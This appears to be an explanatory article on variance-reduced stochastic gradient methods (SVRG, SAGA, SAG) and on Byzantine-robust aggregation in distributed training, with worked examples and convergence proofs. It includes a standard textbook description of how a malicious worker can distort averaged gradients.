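# Variance-reduced stochastic gradient methods (SAGA and SVRG) and robust aggregation

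## Finite sums, noisy gradients and malicious workers

Variance-reduced stochastic gradient methods fit a model to a fixed dataset. They estimate each gradient from one or a few samples, which takes little computation, and use gradients saved from earlier steps to cancel most of the random error in the estimate. The two best known are SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient, 2013) and SAGA (2014), an improved version of the older stochastic average gradient method. Robust aggregation addresses a different problem. When many machines train one model together, some may send wrong or malicious updates, and a robust aggregator combines the updates in a way that limits the damage. Variance reduction matters here because the aggregator has little to rely on except how well the honest updates agree with one another. The more they vary at random, the further an attacker can distort an update without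 it standing out.

### The finite-sum problem

Training on stored data usually means minimising an average of losses over m samples:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j f_j(x), with j running from 1 to m.

Here x is the vector of model parameters, and f_j(x) measures how badly the model fits sample j. Optimisers call such an objective a finite sum. Regularised logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, is a convenient case, and Gower, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-Reduced Methods for Machine Learning*, use it throughout their review. Sample j consists of a feature vector a_j and a label b_j, either −1 or +1, and its loss is

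f_j(x) = log(1 + exp(−b_j a_j·x)) + (λ/2)‖x‖².

The model's prediction is the sign of a_j·x. The first term is close to zero when the prediction is right by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of a mistake. The second term penalises large parameters, which discourages overfitting. Least squares and deep networks have the same form with a different f_j.

Gradient descent repeats the update x ← x − γ∇f(x), where γ is the step size (often called the "learning rate" in machine learning). Each step computes the gradient on all m samples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which dates to Robbins and Monro in 1951, instead draws one index j uniformly at random and takes the step x ← x − γ∇f_j(x). Every index is equally likely, so the expected value of ∇f_j(x) is ∇f(x), and each step takes 1/m as much computation. Gower, Schmidt and colleagues compared the two methods by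 passes over the data on a logistic regression with 8,124 samples and 112 parameters, and SGD was far ahead in the early passes.

### L, μ and κ

Two constants control how fast these methods can go. The function f is L-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The function f is μ-strongly convex if f(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is convex, meaning that f curves upward at least as much as a parabola of curvature μ. For a twice-differentiable function, the two conditions together put the curvature in every direction between μ and L. Their ratio κ = L/μ, which is at least 1, is the condition number. When κ is close to 1, the level sets of f are nearly round and gradient descent heads almost straight for the minimum. When κ is large, f is shaped like a long narrow valley and the iterates tend to bounce between its walls.

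In the logistic example, each sample's loss has smoothness constant ‖a_j‖²/4 + λ, and μ is at least λ. If the feature vectors have norm one and λ = 0.001, κ is at most 251.

Write x⋆ for the minimiser and x_k for the iterate after k steps. For gradient descent with γ = 1/L, the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that

‖x_k − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^k ‖x_0 − x⋆‖².

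The error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, which is called linear convergence. With κ = 251, about 3,500 steps are enough to cut the squared distance by a factor of a million. Each step takes a full pass over the dataset, so when m is large, people look for methods that need less computation.

### Why SGD stops short

SGD with a constant step size does not converge to x⋆ because the individual gradients ∇f_j(x⋆) are generally nonzero, even though their average is zero. An iterate that landed exactly on x⋆ would leave it on the next step.

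Two samples are enough to show that SGD with a constant step size γ does not settle at the minimum. Let f_1(x) = ½(x − 1)² and f_2(x) = ½(x + 1)², so that their average has its minimum at 0. The two gradients there are −1 and +1, so SGD starting from 0 moves to γ or −γ. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, derives the exact expected squared error for quadratics of this kind. Each step multiplies the old error by (1 − γ)² and adds γ²σ² from the random draw, where σ² is the variance of the stochastic gradient (here 1). With a constant γ, the error approaches γσ²/(2 − γ) and stays there however many more steps are taken. This limit is about 0.053 for γ = 0.1 and about 0.005 for γ = 0.01.

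The same balance holds far beyond quadratics. Let σ⋆² be the average of ‖∇f_j(x⋆)‖² over the samples, which is the sampling noise left at the minimum. Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019), in *SGD*, prove that for a small enough constant step

E‖x_k − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − γμ)^k ‖x_0 − x⋆‖² + 2γσ⋆²/μ.

The proof expands the squared distance after one step into the old squared distance, a cross term and γ² times the squared length of the stochastic gradient. On average, the cross term multiplies the old squared distance by at most 1 − γμ and leaves an extra negative term, which offsets everything in the last term except 2γ²σ⋆². The remainders from all steps form a geometric series whose sum is at most 2γσ⋆²/μ.

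That last quantity is the error floor. It is an upper bound, but a sharper analysis can't remove it, because *Error Lower Bounds of Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) contains a matching lower bound, also proportional to the step size. The one exception is when the model is flexible enough to fit every sample perfectly. Every ∇f_j(x⋆) is then zero, so σ⋆² is zero and the floor disappears. Gower, Loizou and colleagues note that this often happens with deep networks.

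Halving γ halves the floor but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach it. The usual remedy is to start with a constant step and then shrink it in proportion to 1/k. Gower, Loizou and colleagues show that the error then goes to zero, with a leading term of 8σ⋆²/(μ²k), but convergence is no longer linear. To go from an error of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, gradient descent in the example above needs about 1,700 more steps, whereas SGD needs a thousand times as many steps in total. A better proof would not remove this limit, since Weissmann shows that in the quadratic case with steps proportional to 1/k, the error stays above a constant multiple of 1/k. The schedule is also hard to tune, because shrinking the steps too early stalls the method and shrinking them too late wastes computation. Averaging the gradients of a batch of b samples divides the variance by b, but each step then requires b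 times as many gradient computations.

SVRG and SAGA correct each stochastic gradient so that its variance goes to zero as the iterates approach x⋆, which lets them use a constant step size.

On a single machine, the value of that precision is debatable. The m samples are a random draw from a larger population, and Weissmann shows that, for strongly convex losses, the expected squared distance between the finite-sum minimiser and the population minimiser is at most of order 1/m. Solving the finite sum much more accurately than that may not improve results on new data. When some machines are untrustworthy, though, noise does a second kind of harm.

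### One server, n workers, some of them Byzantine

In the standard distributed setting, one server holds the parameters x and n workers hold the data. In each round, the server sends x to all the workers, and each worker returns a stochastic gradient computed on its own samples. The server then averages the n gradients and takes a step.

A Byzantine worker is a participant that may return anything. The word comes from a 1982 problem posed by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) assumes that at most a fraction δ of the n workers are Byzantine, and that these stay the same from round to round. They can collude and can see everything the honest workers compute. The goal is to minimise the average loss of the honest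 workers only, since a Byzantine worker's data may be meaningless. Guarantees need δ below one half, because if half the workers send one vector and the other half send another, the messages don't show which half is honest.

Plain averaging fails against a single attacker. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, give the construction in one line. Let the honest workers send g_1, …, g_{n−1}, and let the last worker send

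−(g_1 + … + g_{n−1}).

If an attacker sends minus the sum of the other workers' gradients, the average is zero and the model never moves. Worse, with n workers in total, it can send n·v minus that sum, which makes the average equal to any vector v and lets it steer the model wherever it wants. Adding honest workers does not help, because one attacker among ten thousand workers can do the same.

When the honest gradients roughly agree, however, a simple length check would catch this attack, because the malicious message is about n − 1 times as long as an ordinary one. A more careful attacker sends a message that could pass for an honest gradient. The range of such messages depends on how widely the honest gradients scatter.

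### Where bad workers come from

Much of the literature is motivated by federated learning, in which phones, sensors or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to the server. The server cannot inspect the data, and Wu and colleagues point out that devices may be unreliable or hacked.

Newer training runs are open to participants over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) with peers who needed no permission to join. A validator scored submissions largely by how much each one lowered the loss on small batches of data. The run also rescaled each submission relative to the median length to keep any one participant from dominating. It still averaged the selected updates, so its safety depended on scoring and rescaling rather than on the kind of aggregator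 the theory covers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a 40-day run with 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, with 669 joins and 607 departures. Their system admits a newcomer only after checking its software package.

Hardware faults can corrupt training even when no worker is malicious. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, describe silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces a wrong number without raising an error, and that number enters the parameter update. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite published reports that Google encountered such disruptions every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models and that Meta had six in a 54-day run. Meta's six are far fewer than the 419 unexpected interruptions that Avraham and colleagues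 cite for its Llama 3 over the same length of time, but interruptions are noticeable when they happen.

Altenbernd and colleagues also injected faults into small language models on a single graphics card. Many had little effect, but some faults in the backward pass, which computes gradients, raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faulty chips do not collude or adapt, so the Byzantine model is much more pessimistic than hardware faults alone would justify, but its guarantee covers both faults and attacks.

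### Two reasons why honest workers disagree

Honest workers' gradients differ for two reasons, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing the two. Let f_i be the average loss over worker i's m samples, let g_i be its stochastic gradient, and let f now be the average of f_i over the honest workers.

- Sampling noise, σ², is the variance of a worker's stochastic gradient around that worker's own full gradient: E‖g_i(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖².
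- Data heterogeneity, ζ², is the average over honest workers of ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖², the squared distance between a worker's full gradient and the honest mean.

Theorems usually assume upper bounds on σ² and ζ² that hold at every x. The expected squared distance of an honest message from ∇f(x), averaged over workers, is exactly σ² + ζ², because each worker's sampling error has mean zero and the cross term in the expanded square therefore vanishes.

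The same data can produce variance within workers (σ²) or between them (ζ²), depending on how the samples are divided. For example, four samples have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the loss on a value z is ½(x − z)². If worker A holds 3 and 1 and worker B holds −1 and −3, each worker's gradients have variance 1 and the workers' full gradients lie at distance 2 from their mean, so σ² = 1 and ζ² = 4. If A instead holds 1 and −1 and B holds 3 and −3, the full gradients coincide, so ζ² = 0, while σ², averaged over the two workers, is 5, which equals the total σ² + ζ² in the first split.

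An engineer in a datacentre can make ζ² small by shuffling the data across machines, but in federated learning the data have to stay where they are. Larger batches and variance reduction only reduce σ², so workers' gradients would still differ by ζ² even if every worker computed its full gradient at each step. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, therefore treat σ² and ζ² as separate challenges for any robust aggregation rule.

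The papers use conflicting notation. The worst conflict is over κ, which Ruan and colleagues and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) use for a constant that measures the quality of a robust aggregator. From here on, κ always means L/μ, and the other symbols keep the meanings given below.

| Quantity | Symbol | Other names in the literature |
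| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored samples (per worker, if there are several workers) | m | n in Gower, Schmidt and colleagues; J in Wu and colleagues |
| Workers | n | W in Wu and colleagues |
| Fraction of Byzantine workers | δ | α in Wu and colleagues; b/n in Ruan and colleagues |
| Sampling noise | σ² | "inner variation" in Wu and colleagues |
| Data heterogeneity | ζ² | "outer variation" in Wu and colleagues; G² in Ruan and colleagues |
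| Step size | γ | α_k in Weissmann |

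## How SVRG and SAGA cancel sampling noise

SVRG and SAGA remove most of SGD's sampling noise with a device from Monte Carlo simulation, the control variate.

### Control variates

Suppose the mean of a random variable X takes a lot of computation to find, but we already know the mean of another variable Y that tends to be high when X is high. If a draw of Y is 2 above its mean, X is probably too high by a similar amount, so subtracting 2 from X should give a better estimate of E[X]. Y is then called a control variate for X. In finite-sum training, X is ∇f_j(x), the gradient of a randomly drawn sample j at the current iterate, and Y is an older gradient of the same sample.

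Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014), in *SAGA*, put an adjustable weight α between 0 and 1 on the correction:

θ_α = α(X − Y) + E[Y].

Its mean and variance are

E[θ_α] = αE[X] + (1 − α)E[Y],

Var(θ_α) = α²[Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)].

For vectors, the variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, and the covariance is the expected inner product of the two deviations. With α = 1, the estimate is unbiased for any Y, but a poor choice of Y can make it noisier, because its variance is below Var(X) only if the covariance exceeds half of Var(Y). Reducing α below 1 multiplies the variance by α², but it also pulls the mean towards E[Y], which is out of date.

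Three methods come from this one formula:

- SVRG takes α = 1 and Y = ∇f_j(w), where w is a past iterate that serves as the reference point for all samples.
- SAGA also takes α = 1, but Y is the latest gradient that the method happened to compute for sample j.
- SAG, the older stochastic average gradient method, uses the same Y as SAGA with α = 1/m.

Two samples are enough to follow all of them by hand. Let

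f₁(x) = ½x² + 3x and f₂(x) = (3/2)x² − 3x.

Their average is f(x) = x², which has its minimum at 0. The sample gradients are x + 3 and 3x − 3, and the full gradient is 2x. Each sample gradient differs from the full gradient by 3 − x in one direction or the other, so a single SGD draw has variance (3 − x)², which is 9 at the minimum.

At x = 0.5, the sample gradient X is 3.5 or −1.5, and the same sample's gradient Y at the earlier point w = 1 is 4 or 0, respectively. The variances of X and Y are 6.25 and 4, and their covariance is 5. With α = 1, the corrected estimate has variance 6.25 + 4 − 2 × 5 = 0.25, 25 times smaller than SGD's.

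A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In this example E[X] is 1 and E[Y] is 2, so the expected squared error of θ_α is 0.25α² + (1 − α)². The error is 0.25 at α = 1, where the estimate is unbiased, and 0.2 at α = 0.8. SAG's weight for two samples, α = ½, gives a larger error of 0.3125.

In their review of variance reduction, Gower and colleagues describe an idealised method that uses each sample's gradient at the minimum, ∇f_j(x⋆), as its control variate. In the example, this replaces the two sample gradients with x and 3x, whose variance, x², goes to 0 as x does. Those gradients are unknown until the problem is solved, so SVRG and SAGA use gradients from past iterates instead, which approach the ideal ones as the iterates converge.

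### SVRG

Johnson and Zhang, in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, organise the method as two nested loops. Let T be the number of steps in the inner loop. Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Compute the full gradient ∇f(w) at the reference point w, which takes one pass over all m samples, and set x = w.
2. Draw a sample j uniformly at random and form v = ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(w) + ∇f(w).
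3. Take the step x ← x − γv.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T steps are complete.
5. Choose a new reference point from the inner iterates and start again.

For step 5, Johnson and Zhang's proof needs a random choice among the inner iterates, but in their experiments they took the last one. Defazio (2014), in *New Optimisation Methods for Machine Learning*, argues that this works because the last iterate very probably has a lower loss than the average iterate of the loop. An implementation that follows the proof can avoid storing the whole trajectory by drawing the random index in advance and keeping only that iterate (Lodhi, 2026, *Variance Reduction Note 4*).

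The advice on T conflicts. Johnson and Zhang used T = 2m for convex problems and 5m for neural networks. Gower and colleagues used T = m and report that it tends to work well, while Defazio and colleagues consider T = m conservative and far from the best performance. The best value in theory depends on the condition number, which is often unknown.

There is another way to see what step 2 does. The correction amounts to adding a linear term to each sample's loss, and because the m linear terms cancel in the average, f itself does not change. SVRG is then plain SGD on the tilted losses. With reference point w, the tilted losses in the example are

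½x² + wx and (3/2)x² − wx.

The slopes of +3 and −3 that caused the sampling noise at the minimum have become +w and −w. If w = 1, the minima of the two tilted losses are at −1 and 1/3, instead of −3 and 1 for the original losses. If w = 0, both minima are at 0, so both samples have zero slope there.

### Unbiasedness and the variance bound

The estimate v is unbiased because the average of ∇f_j(w) over all samples is exactly ∇f(w):

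E[v] = ∇f(x) − ∇f(w) + ∇f(w) = ∇f(x).

This holds for every x and w, provided that the method fixes w before it draws j.

For the variance, assume that every individual f_j is L-smooth, and not only their average. (In the example this means L = 3, although f alone has smoothness constant 2.) Write u_j = ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(w) for the change in sample j's gradient between w and x, and ū for the average change, which equals ∇f(x) − ∇f(w). Then v − ∇f(x) = u_j − ū. The expected squared length of a deviation from the mean is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so

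E‖v − ∇f(x)‖² = (1/m) Σ_j ‖u_j‖² − ‖ū‖².

Dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side larger, and smoothness gives ‖u_j‖ ≤ L‖x − w‖ for every j. Hence

E‖v − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ L²‖x − w‖².

The argument does not use convexity. SVRG's noise depends on how far the iterate has moved since the last full pass, not on the size of the individual gradients. If x and w both converge to x⋆, the distance between them goes to zero, and so does the noise.

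The bound can be quite loose. Fareed and Lodhi (2026) stress in *Variance Reduction Note 5* that, in the exact expression, only the part of the change that differs from sample to sample contributes noise. If every sample's gradient changes by the same vector between w and x, the variance is zero however large the change. In the example, the gradient of f₁ changes by x − w and that of f₂ by 3(x − w). The average change is 2(x − w), and each sample's change differs from it by |x − w|, so the variance is (x − w)², one ninth of the bound.

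Johnson and Zhang also measured the variance of the update (the step size times the direction) while training a regularised logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The variance fell during training for SVRG but stayed high for SGD with a fixed step. It also fell for SGD with a carefully tuned decreasing schedule, but only because the steps were shrinking, and the variance of the gradients stayed as high as before. SVRG ran with a constant step of 0.025, while the constant steps they plotted for SGD were between 0.001 and 0.005.

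In the distributed setting, each worker can apply the same correction using its own m samples and its own full gradient at w. The variance of its messages around its full gradient at x is then at most L²‖x − w‖², which replaces the fixed sampling noise σ².

### Stale reference points

"Variance-reduced" is a slightly misleading name, because nothing guarantees that v is less noisy than a plain stochastic gradient at any given step. The example makes this easy to check:

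| Iterate x | Reference point w | SGD variance (3 − x)² | SVRG variance (x − w)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, SVRG is noisier than SGD. At x = 3 both sample gradients are 6, so SGD has no sampling error. The old gradients at w = 0 are +3 and −3, and subtracting them adds noise. In terms of control variates, the covariance is zero and Var(Y) is 9. This happens even though the reference point w = 0 is the minimum. In this example, SVRG is less noisy than SGD when x is closer to w than to 3.

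The problem is milder in the second row, where the iterate is at the minimum but the reference point is not. The next step moves the iterate away by γ in one direction or the other, and this noise persists until the method takes a new reference point.

I suspect these cases matter most early in training, when the iterate moves fast and the sample gradients are still largely similar. Johnson and Zhang started their SVRG runs after running ordinary SGD for one pass over the data on convex problems and ten passes on neural networks.

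### Loopless SVRG

Since the reference point matters this much, when should the method replace it? Kovalev, Horváth and Richtárik (2019), in *Don't Jump Through Hoops and Remove Those Loops*, leave it to chance. The outer loop makes SVRG harder to analyse, and it forces the user to choose T, whose best value depends on a strong-convexity constant that is often unknown or badly underestimated. Their loopless version has a single loop:

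1. Draw a sample j and form v = ∇f_j(x) − ∇f_j(w) + ∇f(w), as before.
2. Keep a copy of the current x and take the step x ← x − γv.
3. With a small probability p, make the copy from step 2 the new reference point and compute the full gradient there. Otherwise keep the old w and ∇f(w).

A full pass happens every 1/p steps on average, and p is usually set to 1/m. Hofmann, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues (*Variance Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Neighbors*, 2015) had already analysed a version with the same coin flip, as Kovalev and colleagues acknowledge.

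Fareed and Lodhi trace a short run on a family of quadratics that includes the running example. The run starts at x = w = 1 with γ = 1/8. The first direction is exact because x and w coincide, and it takes x to 0.75. If the next draw is f₂, the direction is 3x − w = 1.25 and x moves to 19/32, about 0.594. If the coin then triggers a refresh, the reference point w becomes 0.75 and the variance of the next direction is about 0.024. Otherwise w stays at 1 and the variance is about 0.165, nearly seven times as large, although the iterate is the same either way. The noise is not zero even right after a refresh because the new reference point is the iterate from before the step.

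Because a coin flip decides when to refresh the reference point, both the point's age and the total amount of computation are random. With p = 1/m, once a run is well under way, there is roughly a 5% chance that the reference point is more than 3m steps old. Fareed and Lodhi give an example with m = 100 samples, p = 1/100 and a budget of 600 sample gradients. A run of 100 steps uses 400 on average and stays within the budget with probability 0.98. Adding one more step lowers that probability to 0.92, because the budget then allows only two refreshes after the initial pass instead of three.

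### SAGA

SAGA never makes a full pass after the start. It keeps a gradient table with one entry y_j per sample, which holds the latest gradient computed for that sample, and it also keeps the mean ȳ of the table. To begin, it computes all m gradients at the initial point. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a sample j uniformly at random.
2. Compute ∇f_j(x) and the correction r = ∇f_j(x) − y_j.
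3. Take the step x ← x − γ(ȳ + r).
4. Replace the table entry y_j by the new gradient ∇f_j(x).
5. Update the mean: ȳ ← ȳ + r/m.

Fareed and Lodhi (2026), in *Variance Reduction Note 6*, warn that the step has to use the old mean ȳ. A program that updates ȳ before adding r counts the correction 1 + 1/m times. With the old mean, the direction is unbiased for the same reason as in SVRG: the average of y_j over a random j is ȳ, however old the entries are.

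The variance bound carries over as well. Let z_j be the iterate at which SAGA last computed sample j's gradient. Repeating the SVRG proof with z_j in place of w gives

E‖v − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ (L²/m) Σ_j ‖x − z_j‖²,

so the noise depends on the average squared distance to m different reference points. SVRG is the special case in which they are all equal. Hofmann and colleagues treat the two methods as members of one family for this reason. In both, every stored gradient has the same probability of replacement at each step, but SAGA replaces one entry every time, while their version of SVRG occasionally replaces all of them at once.

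In the running example the entries are y₁ = z₁ + 3 and y₂ = 3z₂ − 3. If SAGA draws f₁, its direction misses the full gradient by

−x + (3z₂ − z₁)/2,

and if it draws f₂, it misses by the same amount with the opposite sign. When z₁ = z₂ = w this reduces to the SVRG error, w − x. When the two points differ, the result can be better or worse than SVRG's.

To see both, repeat the earlier run with SAGA. Again x starts at 1 with γ = 1/8, the first step takes it to 0.75, and both table points are still 1. The second draw can be f₁ or f₂, with equal probability. These are the variances of the third direction:

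| Second draw | x afterwards | SGD | SVRG, w = 1 kept | SVRG, refreshed to w = 0.75 | SAGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 0.531 | 6.09 | 0.220 | 0.048 | 0.353 |
| f₂ | 0.594 | 5.79 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.001 |

After SAGA draws f₂, its noise almost vanishes because the errors of the two table entries happen to nearly cancel. After it draws f₁, it is noisier than SVRG with the old reference point, even though SAGA has one fresh entry and SVRG has none, because replacing a single entry has made the table uneven. All the corrected gradients still have far lower variance than SGD's.

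Fareed and Lodhi isolate the effect of an uneven table with two losses of equal curvature, ½x² + x and ½x² − x, whose average has its minimum at 0. On this problem SVRG's direction is exact for any reference point, because both gradients change by the same amount between any two points. SAGA's direction is noisy, with a variance of one quarter of the squared gap between the two table points. With γ = ½ and a start at 4, one possible run reaches the minimum after three steps, with table points at 1 and 4. The gap of 3 gives a variance of 9/4, so the next direction is +1.5 or −1.5 and the iterate jumps from the minimum to −0.75 or 0.75. The distance to the minimum therefore doesn't fully describe the state of a SAGA run, and the convergence proofs also have to track the errors in the table.

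Hofmann and colleagues note that a table entry is on average m steps old, but ages vary a great deal. After m draws, about 37% of the entries in a large table still date from initialisation. Fareed and Lodhi calculate that drawing every sample at least once takes m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) steps on average. For the logistic regression with 8,124 samples from the introduction, that is about 78,000 steps, or nearly ten passes' worth.

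### SAG and the case for bias

SAG, introduced in *Minimizing Finite Sums with the Stochastic Average Gradient* (Schmidt, Le Roux and Bach, 2013), came before both methods. It draws a sample, replaces that sample's entry in the table, and then steps along the table's average. In SAGA's notation, this direction is ȳ + r/m instead of ȳ + r, which is the α = 1/m case of the control variate. Given the same table, SAG's direction has 1/m² times the variance of SAGA's, but it is biased towards the average of the old gradients.

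With many samples, r/m is tiny, and SAG in effect follows the table average. This works even though some entries are many passes old, because the average includes exactly one gradient per sample, all weighted equally, as in the full gradient. Momentum, a standard extra in SGD, also averages past gradients, but it weights them by how recent they are, so a sample drawn twice in a row counts twice and another may hardly count at all. This is why momentum does not remove the error floor.

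In the running example with x held at 0, SGD's gradients are +3 or −3 at random. A running average that gives each gradient 0.9 times the weight of the next newer one has a long-run variance of 9 × 0.1/1.9, about 0.47, and more draws do not lower it. Once SAG has drawn both samples, its table contains one 3 and one −3, which average to exactly 0.

The bias makes SAG hard to analyse, and Schmidt and colleagues needed a computer to verify some steps of their convergence proof. SAGA removes the bias by dropping a factor of 1/m, and its proof is much shorter. *A Short and Unified Convergence Analysis of the SAG, SAGA, and IAG* (2026) has since given a shorter proof for SAG, in an analysis that also covers SAGA and their ancestor, the incremental aggregated gradient method (IAG). IAG is the same as SAG except that it uses the samples in a fixed cyclic order. According to Schmidt and colleagues,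 drawing the samples at random allows a much larger step size.

### Memory and computation

SAGA's corrections require extra memory, while SVRG's require extra gradient computations. An SVRG round uses m sample gradients for the full pass and two for each inner step, one at x and one at w. Over T inner steps, this averages 2 + m/T sample gradients per step.

| Method | Sample gradients per step | Stored besides x |
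| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 1 | nothing |
| SAG | 1 | m gradients and their mean |
| SAGA | 1, after m at the start | m gradients and their mean |
| SVRG | 2 + m/T | w and ∇f(w) |
| Loopless SVRG | 2 + pm on average, after m at the start | w and ∇f(w) |

With T = m or p = 1/m, SVRG computes an average of three gradients per step. Johnson and Zhang's settings reduce that to 2.5 for convex problems and 2.2 for neural networks, but make the reference points older. According to Defazio and colleagues, SVRG in practice needs two to three times as many gradient computations as SAGA for the same progress. SAGA has one parameter to tune, the step size, while standard SVRG has two.

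Much of SVRG's extra work goes into full passes that are more precise than the early steps need. In *Stop Wasting My Gradients*, Babanezhad, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) instead estimate the reference gradient ∇f(w) from a batch of samples that grows during training. The error in this estimate is fixed within a round, so it biases every step of the round in the same direction. Babanezhad and colleagues prove that SVRG keeps its convergence rate if this error shrinks fast enough.

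SAGA's table holds m vectors of length d, where d is the number of parameters. For linear models it is much smaller. The data part of sample j's gradient in logistic regression is

−b_j/(1 + exp(b_j a_j·x)) × a_j,

and the feature vector a_j is already in the dataset, so one number per sample is enough. The regularisation term λx does not need a table at all, because the method can compute it exactly at each step. For the problem with 8,124 samples and 112 parameters, this cuts the table from about 910,000 numbers to 8,124. SVRG gains from the same trick: if it saves one number per sample during each full pass, it needs only one new gradient per inner step. Defazio and colleagues prefer SAGA for linear models, both in theory and in practice.

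When data are sparse, an SGD step changes only the coordinates of x that match the sample's nonzero features (leaving regularisation aside). The stored mean in SVRG or SAGA is usually nonzero everywhere, so a naive implementation has to update all d coordinates at every step. The standard fix is to delay each coordinate's update until a sample uses it.

This shortcut for storing the table doesn't work for neural networks. Johnson and Zhang's test network for MNIST had one hidden layer of 100 units and about 80,000 parameters. With 60,000 training images, a full gradient table would hold 4.8 billion numbers, or 19 gigabytes in single precision, while SVRG stores two vectors of 80,000 numbers each.

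## How fast SVRG and SAGA converge

On a smooth, strongly convex finite sum, SVRG and SAGA converge linearly with a constant step size. The number of sample gradients they need grows with m + κ, compared with m × κ for gradient descent.

### The SVRG theorem

Johnson and Zhang assume that every sample loss f_j is convex and L-smooth, that the average f is μ-strongly convex, and that each new reference point is a uniformly random choice among the T inner iterates of the round. Let w_s be the reference point after s rounds. Then

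E[f(w_s)] − f(x⋆) ≤ q^s [f(w_0) − f(x⋆)], with

q = 1/(μγ(1 − 2Lγ)T) + 2Lγ/(1 − 2Lγ),

as long as q is below 1. With the step γ = 0.1/L, the factor 1 − 2Lγ is 0.8, so the second term is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The first term becomes 12.5κ/T, which is also 0.25 if T = 50κ. Each round then halves the expected gap between the loss and its minimum.

The proof shows where the two terms come from. It bounds the mean squared length of the SVRG direction at an iterate x by 4L times the sum of two loss gaps, f(x) − f(x⋆) and f(w) − f(x⋆). Expanding the squared distance to x⋆ at each inner step and adding up all T steps gives

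2γ(1 − 2Lγ)T · E[f(w_{s+1}) − f(x⋆)] ≤ ‖w_s − x⋆‖² + 4Lγ²T [f(w_s) − f(x⋆)].

Because the reference point is chosen at random from the inner iterates, the expected loss at w_{s+1} equals the average loss over those iterates. Strong convexity bounds ‖w_s − x⋆‖² by 2/μ times the loss gap, and dividing through gives q. The first term of q comes from the starting distance, and a longer inner loop shrinks it. The second term comes from noise, and only a smaller step shrinks it.

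Even with the most favourable step size, γ = 1/(8L), the theorem guarantees progress only when T exceeds 16κ. Johnson and Zhang's setting for convex problems, T = 2m, is therefore guaranteed to make progress only when κ is below m/8.

Each round takes m + 2T sample gradients. With m = 10⁶, κ = 10⁴ and T = 50κ = 500,000, a round takes two million sample gradients, or two passes over the data, and halves the gap. Shrinking the gap by a factor of a million takes 20 rounds, or 40 passes. Doubling T to m gives q = 0.375 with three passes per round, which is about the same progress per pass. Setting T = 2m gives q = 0.3125 with five passes per round, which is less progress per pass.

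Lodhi adds that the proof also needs the full gradient at the reference point to be exact.

### SAGA's rates

Defazio and colleagues prove several rates for SAGA under slightly different assumptions. If every f_j is convex, L-smooth and also μ-strongly convex, the step γ = 1/(2(μm + L)) gives

E‖x_k − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − 1/(2(m + κ)))^k · C,

C = ‖x_0 − x⋆‖² + (m/(μm + L)) [f(x_0) − f(x⋆)].

If only the average f is strongly convex, the step size drops to 1/(3(μm + L)) and the guaranteed shrinkage per iteration drops to 1/(6(m + κ)).

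Both steps contain μ, which is often unknown. The step γ = 1/(3L) avoids the problem: with it, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − min{1/(4m), 1/(3κ)} per step, whatever μ happens to be. The same step also works when the objective is merely convex, meaning that μ may be zero. The guarantee is then for the average x̄_k of the first k iterates:

E[f(x̄_k)] − f(x⋆) ≤ (1/k) (8L‖x_0 − x⋆‖² + 4m [f(x_0) − f(x⋆)]).

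This is a 1/k rate, like gradient descent's, while SGD gets 1/√k under the same assumptions. However, the factor 4m keeps the right-hand side above the starting gap until k exceeds 4m, so the bound is uninformative during the first four passes.

### A proof that tracks two errors

The strongly convex case has a shorter proof. Gorbunov, Hanzely and Richtárik (2019) obtained the rate as one case of a general theorem in *A Unified Theory of SGD*, and Fareed and Lodhi wrote out the direct proof that follows. This proof assumes that every f_j is convex and L-smooth, that f is μ-strongly convex, and that SAGA samples uniformly and independently.

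Write h(x) = f(x) − f(x⋆) for the loss gap. The proof follows two errors, the squared distance to the solution and the error in the gradient table:

D_k = ‖x_k − x⋆‖²,

H_k = (1/m) Σ_j ‖y_j − ∇f_j(x⋆)‖².

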